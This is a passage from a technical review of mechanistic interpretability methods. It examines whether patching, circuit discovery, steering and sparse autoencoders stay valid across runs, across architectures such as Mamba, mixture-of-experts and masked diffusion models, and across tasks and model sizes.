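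Which control to use depends on the claim. Makelov and colleagues trained their search on a randomly weighted stand-in for the MLP layer and found a direction with a larger effect than the one in the real layer. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned. But a random control can't distinguish between two explanations that both outperform it. The two-node network would easily outperform random networks at copying its input, and all three circuits would still pass the faithfulness test.

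### Results that change between runs

When repeated runs give different explanations, the cause may be too little data or a task with several equally good answers. If two attention heads can each do the same job, small changes in the prompts or settings may decide which one a search selects, no matter how many prompts it uses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies this kind of variation in EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients and did well in *MIB*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by the same group as evidence that circuits can change with minor experimental choices. One run can therefore have a high faithfulness score even if another run finds a different circuit. Reporting how often each edge appears across runs would reveal these differences, although an edge that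 appears every time may still do so because of an assumption that all the runs share.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In Leask and colleagues' comparison (2025), a third of features were missing from the smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary has room for more features, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. But the smaller dictionary isn't a complete list of the model's features, and researchers can't tell from a dictionary's training whether it is large enough.

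### Defect, fact or harmless

Whether several valid explanations are a problem depends on why there are several. The two-node network has two sufficient pathways, so it would be wrong to report one of them as *the* circuit. A researcher can correctly report that either pathway is enough, and support this with two more interventions. But when a method finds an algorithm in a random network, the method is at fault, because it would have found the algorithm whatever the network had learned.

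Méloux and colleagues think an explanation could be good enough without being unique, as long as it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria, and Méloux and colleagues suggest accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out and combining several kinds of evidence. They doubt that simplicity would be enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

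They also think that stating the goal resolves the dispute over subspaces, because a direction found by distributed alignment search can still be useful for prediction and control. That usefulness is enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but anyone who claims that the network itself uses the direction still has to rule out the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers who believe each network implements one true algorithm need evidence that singles it out.

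Even for control, an alternative explanation is harmless only if the network hasn't changed since the test. If further training made neuron 1 in the toy network always 0, the network would still give the same output for every input, because the output doesn't depend on neuron 1. Patching neuron 3 from input 5 into input 1 would still give 5, but patching the diagonal would now give 1.

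## Whether the methods carry over to other architectures

Further training can change what a patch measures even if the network's answers stay the same, and a different architecture changes far more than the weights. Most of the evidence on patching and ablation comes from transformers in which every component runs on every input. Newer language models often send each token through only a few of their components, and some do without attention altogether. The claim that a method "transfers" to such a model can mean three things:

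- *The procedure runs.* A researcher can find something to replace, and replacing it gives a score.
- *Its validity conditions hold.* The score measures the same quantity as before, with an error of about the same size.
- *It finds a similar mechanism.* The new network seems to do the task in much the same way as a transformer.

When an interpretability method is applied to a new architecture, getting a score is no evidence that the method's validity conditions hold there. A kitchen scale on the Moon would also give a reading, but it would be about a sixth of the object's mass. Finding a similar mechanism in both architectures is only weak evidence, because a method with the same bias in both would also give matching results. If the mechanisms seem to differ, either the networks work differently or the method has failed in one of them.

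### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

A transformer can look back at every earlier token. A *recurrent* model instead keeps a memory of fixed size, its *state*, and updates it with each token. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of their size. Mamba is a *state-space model*, and its layers update their state roughly like this:

new state = decay · old state + weight · current input

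The decay and the weight depend on the current input, so a layer can retain some tokens longer than others. Before this step, a small convolution mixes each token with the few before it.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three methods from transformer research on recurrent models. One is *steering*, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a behaviour. The vector is the average difference between activations from examples with the behaviour and examples without it. The paper compares a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer pretrained on the same data. At the best layer for each behaviour, steering changed the probability of the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Adding a vector to Mamba's state also worked, but steering both the state and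 the residual stream had a smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

Paulo and colleagues also trained a *tuned lens*, a set of affine maps that turn each layer's residual stream into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers, but in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the input token. They trace this to a design choice separate from recurrence, which is that these Mamba models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

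For the third method, probing, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and incorrectly when it mentioned "Bob". Linear probes trained on easy "Alice" questions could still recover the right answers to hard "Bob" questions, with an AUROC above 0.7. Of the three experiments, this comes closest to a test of validity, because the experimenters knew the right answers. But it validates only the claim that the activations contain the information, not that Mamba uses it.

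### Patching Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, applied patching and circuit discovery to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. It was about 96% accurate on IOI prompts with three names, in which two of three people give something to the third. They had to adapt the procedure in several ways:

- Mamba has no attention heads, so they patched whole layers at single positions, and then the convolution and the state inside a layer.
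- To stop a layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, they fed corrupted values into its convolution at every position. This also corrupts the state, which comes after the convolution.
- Edge attribution patching normally adds up an edge's scores over all positions. They kept a separate score for each position.
- They changed the normalised logit difference so that, on prompts the model got wrong, a higher score would not mean a more confident mistake.

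With these changes, most of the evidence pointed to layer 39. Patching the inputs of layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. A search for the smallest set of layers that must move information between tokens always included layer 39, but included layer 0 only 18% of the time. Patching parts of the convolution showed that layer 39 shifts each name one position forward before storing it. Subtracting one name's average activation at layer 39 and adding another's changed the output as intended in more than 95% of cases.

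The procedure runs on Mamba, but two of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's results depend on an assumption they didn't test, that a patch doesn't activate dormant circuits. Lin and Liu call this pathway exclusivity. In the first result, average activations for a name worked equally well in any of the first three name positions. Either the model doesn't record position for these names, or another circuit became active and corrected the misplaced activations. In the second, cutting every connection out of layer 39 except those at the final token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The other connections may be spurious, or a backup circuit may have replaced them.

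The architecture alone shows that some of the theory of patching carries over to Mamba. The identity NIE = PIE + INT still holds, and the curvature bound on the interaction applies because Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream and use smooth functions. But the architecture doesn't determine the size of the interaction. Because the decay depends on the current input, a patch before the state update changes both what the layer stores and how quickly information from older tokens fades. Patching in both directions would measure the resulting interaction, but the single-layer patches of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso go in only one direction, copying corrupted values into the clean run.

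### Similar features, similar circuits

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether Mamba and transformers learn similar features. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small Mamba model and of Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74.

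That figure would be hard to interpret on its own, so they ran two comparisons. Matching Pythia with a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, gave 0.76. Matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match is therefore not due to differences in architecture.

The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so has twice as many candidate features for each match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Two models that process the same tokens could share such features even if the rest of their computation were different.

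A finding about circuits is more informative. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that induction circuits in Mamba resemble those in transformers, except that Mamba uses its convolution to write information about a token into its state one position later. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in a different Mamba model on another task. The two results support each other because they agree, as the readings of Regnault's air thermometers did.

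### State-space models in 2026

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used interpretability methods to improve state-space models. They identified layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model as an information bottleneck. They then selected the activations in that layer whose removal hurt next-token predictions and multiplied them by 5 or 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this kind of scaling improved performance by an average of 8.27% without tuning for any particular benchmark.

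This practical gain supports the bottleneck explanation less well than it seems to, because the selection kept 668 of 768 activation subspaces, so the scaling amplified most of the layer. A redesigned model trained from scratch also did better on tests with long inputs, but the redesign made seven changes at once, so its success can't show that the bottleneck was the cause.

Mohan and colleagues' comparison with a transformer has a similar weakness. Ablating knowledge-related subspaces in Mamba raised perplexity (lower is better) by 46% to 475% on all nine kinds of fact tested. In the transformer, the ablation lowered perplexity on seven of the nine. They conclude that recurrent dynamics strongly influence factual predictions in Mamba. But if removing these subspaces improves the transformer's factual predictions, they were probably not where the facts were stored, and the two ablations may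 not be comparable. Mamba's subspaces were chosen for their sensitivity to the step size of its state update, and a transformer has no such step size.

Hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers, have two ways to carry a name to the end of a sentence. If one can replace the other, patching only the attention heads would understate what those heads do in the intact model. To test for this, a researcher would have to patch each route separately and then both together.

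### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces a layer's single MLP with many smaller networks, called *experts*. A *router* scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Mixtral runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer, and Qwen3.6 runs 8 of 256.

Patching such a model can change which computation runs as well as its inputs:

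1. The researcher replaces one component's output, which changes the residual stream.
2. Every later router computes its scores from the changed stream.
3. If an unselected expert now outscores a selected one, the two trade places.
4. The new expert writes something different to the stream, which can change the selection in still later layers.

At the point where two experts trade places, their scores are equal, and so are their weights. The layer's output therefore jumps by

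weight · (output of new expert − output of old expert)

This breaks the smoothness condition behind both the curvature bound and attribution patching's error formula. For example, suppose a component *m* and its bypass *b* are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later router selects expert A if *m* + *b* is above 1.5, and expert B otherwise. Expert A always outputs 10, and expert B always outputs 0.

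| Run | m + b | Expert | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | A | 10 |
| Denoising | 1 | B | 0 |
| Noising | 1 | B | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | B | 0 |

The denoising effect is 0, the noising effect is 10, and the interaction is 10. But the output is flat on both sides of the switch, so its slope and curvature are zero wherever they exist. Attribution patching would therefore estimate both effects as 0, and the curvature bound would wrongly rule out any interaction. The identity still holds (10 = 0 + 10) because it doesn't require smoothness.

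Pathway exclusivity is also harder to defend in mixture-of-experts models. Researchers discovered that dormant heads in GPT-2 small could take over, but Qwen3.6 has dormant components by design. Its router chooses among the 256 experts in each layer and leaves 248 of them dormant for any given token.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much of the error in gradient-based predictions comes from expert switches. They forced Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 to replace a selected expert with an unselected one, in up to three layers at the last token of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. Their methods for predicting this change included Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching, with five steps.

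On 24 of the questions, they ran every replacement twice, once letting the later routers' selection of experts change and once keeping it fixed. Even with the selection fixed, the experts' weights and everything else could still change in response to the replacement.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, later selection free | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average prediction error, later selection fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
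| Average size of the effect with selection fixed, as a share of its size with selection free | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Almost all the error disappeared once the model could no longer switch experts. Using twenty steps instead of five barely helped while it could still switch, which makes sense because smaller steps can't capture a jump. Xu and colleagues reduced the error by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the set of questions, by estimating the contribution of switches separately. Their method currently takes more computation than running the edited model.

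Only the predictions have these errors, because exact interventions include every switch by construction. The last row of the table is more relevant to exact patching, and it is fairly reassuring: the average effect shrinks by less than a tenth without switches. But that row compares averages of absolute sizes, so switching could strengthen some effects and weaken or even reverse others while leaving the average almost unchanged.

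A study of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to say which of two quantities it estimates:

effect with free selection = effect with later selection fixed + effect of changes in selection

In the small example, the noising effect is 10 if the later router can change its selection and 0 if the researcher keeps expert A running. To predict what the model will do after an edit, a researcher needs the effect with free selection, but the effect with fixed selection is a better guide to what the component contributes to the computation that normally runs. The choice also matters for steering. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found that steering methods from ordinary transformers worked much better in Mixtral if the original selection of experts stayed in place.

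Intervening on the router itself can separate these quantities further. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) forces the choice of experts without changing their input, so that a change in output reflects which experts ran. In later layers the input will still differ, because the forced experts have already written to the residual stream. Forcing experts associated with a format changed the text the model wrote, while forcing those associated with a concept mostly shifted next-token probabilities. *RouteVerify* (2026) intervenes on the router's scores, the experts' combined output or the whole residual stream. It cautions that a larger effect from patching the stream doesn't make routing unimportant, because that patch replaces more of the computation.

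### Which expert carries a fact

The router may select an expert on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one, so there is no corrupted value to compare. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) treat an unselected expert's contribution as zero. They corrupted the subject's tokens with noise, then measured how much the model's recall of a fact recovered when they restored a layer's combined expert output or one expert's share of it. Their expert scores take the layer's selection in each run as given, so they don't show what would happen if the router could select a replacement.

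They chose one layer and one expert in each model on 128 facts and tested them on another 128. The table gives the average rise in the logit difference between the true answer and a false one:

| | Qwen3 (8 of 128 experts run) | Mixtral (2 of 8 experts run) |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's experts | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| The chosen expert alone | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| The chosen expert, compared with other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

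Qwen3's expert accounted for about half the effect, and inserting its contribution from a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert on average, but the selected pair did better than other pairs. Patching the whole layer can therefore succeed even when the arrangement inside it is quite different. The controls make the Qwen3 result credible for this expert under the observed routing. But Lu and colleagues corrupted the prompts with noise, which Zhang and Nanda advise against. In a mixture-of-experts model, the noise may also produce selections of experts that ordinary text wouldn't.

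### Diffusion language models

A *masked diffusion model* starts from an answer made up only of mask tokens and fills in some of them at each step, in any order, until none are left. Its attention runs in both directions, so patching a position before the first changed token can have an effect, which is impossible in GPT-2.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two diffusion models with ordinary transformers of similar size. They added noise to the subject of a fact, restored parts of the network, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. In all four models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most, apart from a later site near the output.

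The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Such a difference could arise because a model is less confident about its answers, so Park and Jo compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident. The difference remained at every level of confidence. Removing MLP outputs and using a gradient-based method both pointed to the same region. One of the diffusion models, Dream, was initialized with the weights of the transformer it was paired with, so it may have inherited the location. The other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch and is better evidence that the two architectures store facts in similar places.

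In the same experiments, editing the weights at that site changed facts successfully in both architectures when the new answer was a single token, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. The usual benchmark can easily hide these failures, because about 98% of its answers are a single token for LLaDA. Park and Jo had fitted each edit to a fully masked answer, but the model also has to complete answers that are partly filled in. Fitting the edit to some of these intermediate states as well restored much of the performance. A patching score from a diffusion model likewise applies to the step at which it was measured, so the estimand should include that step.

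Changes to the residual stream can also affect the choice of output measure. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) patches a model that uses *hyper-connections*, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones. The model recalled so few facts that only 65 of 21,919 prompts were usable for the standard test, so the study instead measured how much each patch changed the overall output distribution. This measure counts any change in the predictions, whether or not it concerns the right answer, so its scores aren't comparable with logit differences.

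Outside language modelling, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies the usual denoising procedure to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. This shows only that the procedure can be applied to such models. FlyHack, a study of a visual network with a fly's wiring, comes closer to testing validity because it compares different interventions.

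### Procedure or validity

The main studies sort as follows:

| Work | Architecture | Does the procedure run? | Did it test a validity condition? | Did it find something similar to transformers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Mamba, RWKV | Yes | Only for probes, against known answers | Yes, with somewhat weaker steering |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba | Yes, after changes | No; backup routes remain possible | Not compared directly |
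| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Mamba | Yes | Whether repeated training gives the same features | Yes, for many features and for induction |
| Mohan and colleagues | State-space models | Yes | No | No, but the two ablations may not be comparable |
| Xu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes; smoothness fails | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Yes, with selection as observed | Whether the effect is specific to one expert | Not tested |
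| Park and Jo | Masked diffusion | Yes, with mask tokens | Partly, with matched confidence and removals | Yes, but weaker |

This is good evidence that the procedures transfer and moderate evidence that some findings do, but it doesn't establish that validity transfers. Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a condition and found that the condition fails for gradient-based estimates in the two mixture-of-experts models they examined. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists transferability beyond transformers as an open problem.

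An experiment to separate validity from procedure would have to keep the mechanism the same while changing the architecture. Researchers could train a transformer, a Mamba model and a mixture-of-experts model to do IOI by the same known steps, including a backup route of known strength. They might adapt the training method that Gupta and colleagues used for InterpBench, which penalises a network when swapped activations don't have the intended effect. They would train a second set of networks to do the same task by different steps, then patch all the networks in both directions. In the mixture-of-experts models, they would patch both with later expert selection free to change and with it held fixed.

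Suppose every network is built so that a particular step contributes 2 logits. If patching estimates about 1.9 in the transformer and in Mamba but 0.4 in the mixture-of-experts model, it can be run on both new architectures, but its validity has carried over only to Mamba. The second set of networks tests whether a method can distinguish different mechanisms. If it reports the same mechanism for both sets, then its finding "similar mechanisms" in ordinary trained models would be little evidence that the mechanisms are similar.

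It is hard to decide when two architectures are carrying out the same steps. A transformer may keep a name at its own position until an attention head copies it, while Mamba moves the name one position forward and stores it in a state with all the other information it keeps. The researchers would have to define the steps by the information they carry, such as which name occurs twice, and then say where each architecture holds that information. They would already know this for the circuits they had trained in, but for an ordinary Mamba model they would need an account of how it stores names.

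## Whether results carry over to other tasks, models and components

A circuit that explains a model's answers to one set of prompts may not explain its answers to another. Two transformers are easier to compare than a transformer and a Mamba model, because both transformers have attention heads and a researcher can run the same patches on each, but a head that copies names in one may have no counterpart in the other. When a result doesn't carry over, either the network does something different in the new case, or it does the same thing and the method measures it less accurately.

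What could change, and how to find out, depends on what the researcher varies:

| What varies | Possible change in the network | Possible change in the method's accuracy | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Other components do the new task | The new task needs another output measure or another kind of corrupted prompt | Alter a shared component and check whether both tasks respond as predicted |
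| The prompts | The model reaches the answer by another route | The replacement values no longer suit the prompts | Search for a circuit on the new prompts and test both circuits on both sets |
| The model's size | Several heads share a role that one head had | Interactions and approximation errors grow or shrink | Patch in both directions, and check estimates against exact patches |
| The training run | Different heads take on the role | A threshold that suits one run misses heads in another | Match heads by what they do, and repeat the search within one run as a baseline |
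| The unit (head, neuron, direction or learned feature) | None | The unit splits or mixes what the model uses | Compare the units' separate effects with the effect of patching them together |

If two experiments use the same network and prompts but study different units, such as a layer and its neurons, the network can't be the reason their results conflict. Suppose patching a whole MLP layer lowers the logit difference by 1.0, while the effects of patching its neurons one at a time add up to 0.3. The neurons' effects must interact, and patching them in groups would show which ones do. Learned features are harder to compare because two sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations differently.

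### When heads in two models are the same

Head 9.9 of one model has no particular reason to resemble head 9.9 of another, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks in what respects two components could correspond, and proposes five axes:

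- *Functional*: they do the same job.
- *Positional*: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relational*: they interact with other components in similar ways, as an induction head does with a previous token head.
- *Configurational*: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

In Trott's view, the functional axis is the only one on which two circuits must match to be called the same. Comparing them on the other axes shows how far the similarity extends, and agreement there makes it more credible that they are the same circuit.

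Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes by looking for heads that attend to the preceding token. A head's score on a sentence is the attention each token gives to the one before it, averaged over all tokens from the second onwards. Trott computed these scores at 16 checkpoints in each of nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

The heads formed at about the same point in training in all four model sizes. The highest score in each model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variance in these scores. The layer in which the heads formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their locations across the four sizes had little in common beyond some sign of a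 peak in the middle layers.

Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Part of this could come from the measure, because it takes the highest score among a model's heads, which tends to rise with the number of heads. A more serious limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that the study defines heads by where they attend and doesn't test what they contribute to the output. It leaves out the one axis Trott considers necessary. It also doesn't use patching, so it can't show whether patching is equally accurate in every run.

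Trott argues that researchers would need a theory of generalisation even if software could search every new model for circuits, without anyone having to predict what it would find. Such a theory would specify what makes two models alike, which is part of what researchers want to know, and they would need it to describe and make sense of a large number of automated results. A stronger reason, I think, is that an automated search uses the same methods as a manual one, so its errors can also vary from model to model. Running the search on a new model produces another circuit but doesn't give researchers grounds for trusting that circuit as much as the last.

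### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Earlier work had suggested that an algorithm can persist while the heads that carry it out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training, for IOI and three other simple tasks. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Late in training, head 11.0 took on more of the role of continuing sequences such as days of the week as head 5.9 lost that role. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

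To find out whether the IOI algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to calculate, for each of its steps,

share = effect of ablating the heads with the expected role / effect of ablating all the heads that could contribute

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They showed no sudden shifts in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some details varied with size. Only the smallest of these models had no duplicate token heads in its circuit.

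This is good evidence that the model still used the known algorithm, but with a share just above 50%, it may also have used a second one. The shares are also ratios of ablation effects, so compensation by other heads can distort them. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. They ranked the edges by gradient-based estimates. If those estimates are less accurate in larger models, more edges would be needed to reach the same faithfulness. Exact patching on a sample of edges at each model size would show how much of the growth is real. They studied one family of models on tasks easy enough for small models, and they expect harder tasks may show different trends.

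Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, varied the model's size and then the task. They first found the same kinds of head for IOI in GPT-2 medium that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. However, the main negative name mover in GPT-2 medium attended only to the wrong name and so helped the model. The measurements carried over less well than the mechanism, since noising and denoising agree much less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small.

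The second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The colour circuit uses three other heads to steer the name movers towards the right object, whereas the IOI circuit steers them away from the wrong name.

Two tasks can use the same head without using the same algorithm. Both tasks here end with the model copying a word from the prompt, which might account for most of the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own comparison, in which both tasks end in "yes" or "no".

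Merullo and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Three inhibition heads and a negative name mover from the IOI circuit weren't helping on this task, so the researchers forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The gain is unsurprising, because they used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The stronger evidence is that the name movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts.

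Hu and colleagues cite both studies as examples of an explanation that is stable at the level of the algorithm but not of the components. I would add that a vaguer description is more likely to stay true when the components change. "Find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one" could describe many different circuits, and tests on new prompts show that it isn't quite right even for GPT-2 small.

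### Published circuits on new prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names. They inserted the words "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink, so that "Mary" occurs twice as well. They called this format DoubleIO, and a version with a third "Mary" TripleIO. An algorithm that suppresses repeated names should fail on both. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in DoubleIO, with odds of about 8 to 1, and the circuit did better than the model:

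| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, published circuit | Faithfulness of published circuit | Faithfulness with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The excess comes from how the test isolates the circuit. Nainani and colleagues mean-ablated every path outside it, including the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Only the signal about "John" remained, so the isolated circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. In the full model, both signals arrive, and head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends about equally to the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention.

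Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits by path patching and found the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. The extra connections all come from the additional occurrences of "Mary". Ordinary IOI sentences don't contain those tokens, so the mechanism seems to have stayed largely the same but been applied to more tokens. This account is incomplete, since the new circuits are less faithful than the original one was on its own prompts. They also don't establish what determines which repeated name the model suppresses, though it performs better when "Mary" comes first.

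A broader test was less encouraging. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each pair of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit performed as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did, counting a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded sampling noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Every pair of sequence-completion variants transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 indirect object identification (IOI) pairs did.

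One of the largest drops in faithfulness occurred in Qwen2.5, on prompts that say which box holds which object and then ask about one box. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Comparing a transferred circuit with the target's own circuit is a good control, because prompts that are hard for the search method should lower both scores. But every circuit in the main comparison kept 5% of the model's edges. A circuit that fails at that size might succeed at 10%, if the edges it lacks rank just below the cutoff. Overlap between circuits was also a poor guide to transfer. The median share of common edges was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

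Successful transfer can also mislead, because a circuit can be faithful on two tasks that the model solves with different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on a mixture of addition and box questions and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms, which they could not have known from its faithfulness scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, and these circuits cluster by prompt format.

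Results from larger models are mixed in the same way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept the heads in its circuit and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. Within the layers that carry the mechanism, the circuit passed this test, as did the circuits in two other models with 3 billion parameters each. A separate check selects heads on one set of prompts and compares them with random heads from the same layers on a new set, to guard against heads that merely fit their sample.

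de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared sums in numerals with the same sums in words, in 13 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format they took the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The overlap with the numeral circuit (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set) was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. By chance it would be about 0.005.

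Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish. Within a format, a model that made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem almost always got it wrong, while heavy use made a right answer more likely but far from certain. Exact patches confirmed that the pattern doesn't come from the approximation in attribution patching. De Varda and colleagues caution that shared neurons don't necessarily carry out the same procedure. They have no theory of when the relationship should hold, so they can use overlap as a predictor in these 13 models but can't say in advance where it will stop working.

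### A case: faithfulness falls on new prompts

Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 90% of the full model's on the prompts researchers used to find it, and 40% on a new format. A different mechanism is only one of several explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit fits peculiarities of the original sample | Test it on fresh prompts in the original format | Faithfulness falls there as well |
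| The model barely does the new task, so a small gap looks large | Report both logit differences | The gap in logits hasn't grown |
| The replacement values don't suit the new prompts | Compute them from the new format, and try several kinds of ablation | Faithfulness recovers or varies widely |
| The original search missed components | Patch heads outside the circuit exactly, on both formats | Some already mattered on the old prompts |
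| The same heads need input from tokens that the old prompts lacked | Restore those connections | Faithfulness recovers without new heads |
| The model uses a different mechanism | Search again on the new prompts, then test both circuits on both formats | Each circuit works only on its own format |

The second explanation is easy to overlook. If the model's logit difference on the old prompts is 3.5 and the circuit's is 3.15, faithfulness is 0.90 and the circuit falls short by 0.35 logits. If on the new prompts the values are 0.5 and 0.2, faithfulness drops to 0.40, even though the shortfall has shrunk to 0.30 logits.

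A score of 0.40 also does not mean that the circuit contains 40% of the mechanism. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on two question-answering benchmarks, so researchers need to compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size on both formats. They also need to repeat the search on different samples of prompts in the same format. If circuits from two samples of the old prompts share only half their edges, a similar overlap between formats is not evidence of a new mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for such tests, measures stability across samples separately from transfer to new data.

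Several explanations can hold at once. On DoubleIO, for example, the ablation distorted the score and the circuit lacked connections. Most of the controls can be run without an account of how the network works, but restoring the right connections requires one. Nainani and colleagues knew where to look for the missing connections because the original IOI study had identified the heads that detect repeated names.

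### What one validated study licenses about the next model

A circuit that passes all these controls in one model supports a claim only about that model on those kinds of prompts. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that changing refusals under the tested conditions doesn't show that an intervention will work against new jailbreaks.

Results from one model can help predict what researchers will find in another. The work on Pythia gives researchers studying IOI in another transformer good reason to look for name movers and for earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention, and to expect both to appear early in training. It gives them little reason to expect these heads in particular layers, and none to expect the same head numbers. They still have to measure the size of the interactions, the error of attribution patching and the circuit's faithfulness in the new model. *Causal Localization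 of Evidence Effects in Transformers* advises that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed for another experimental setting".

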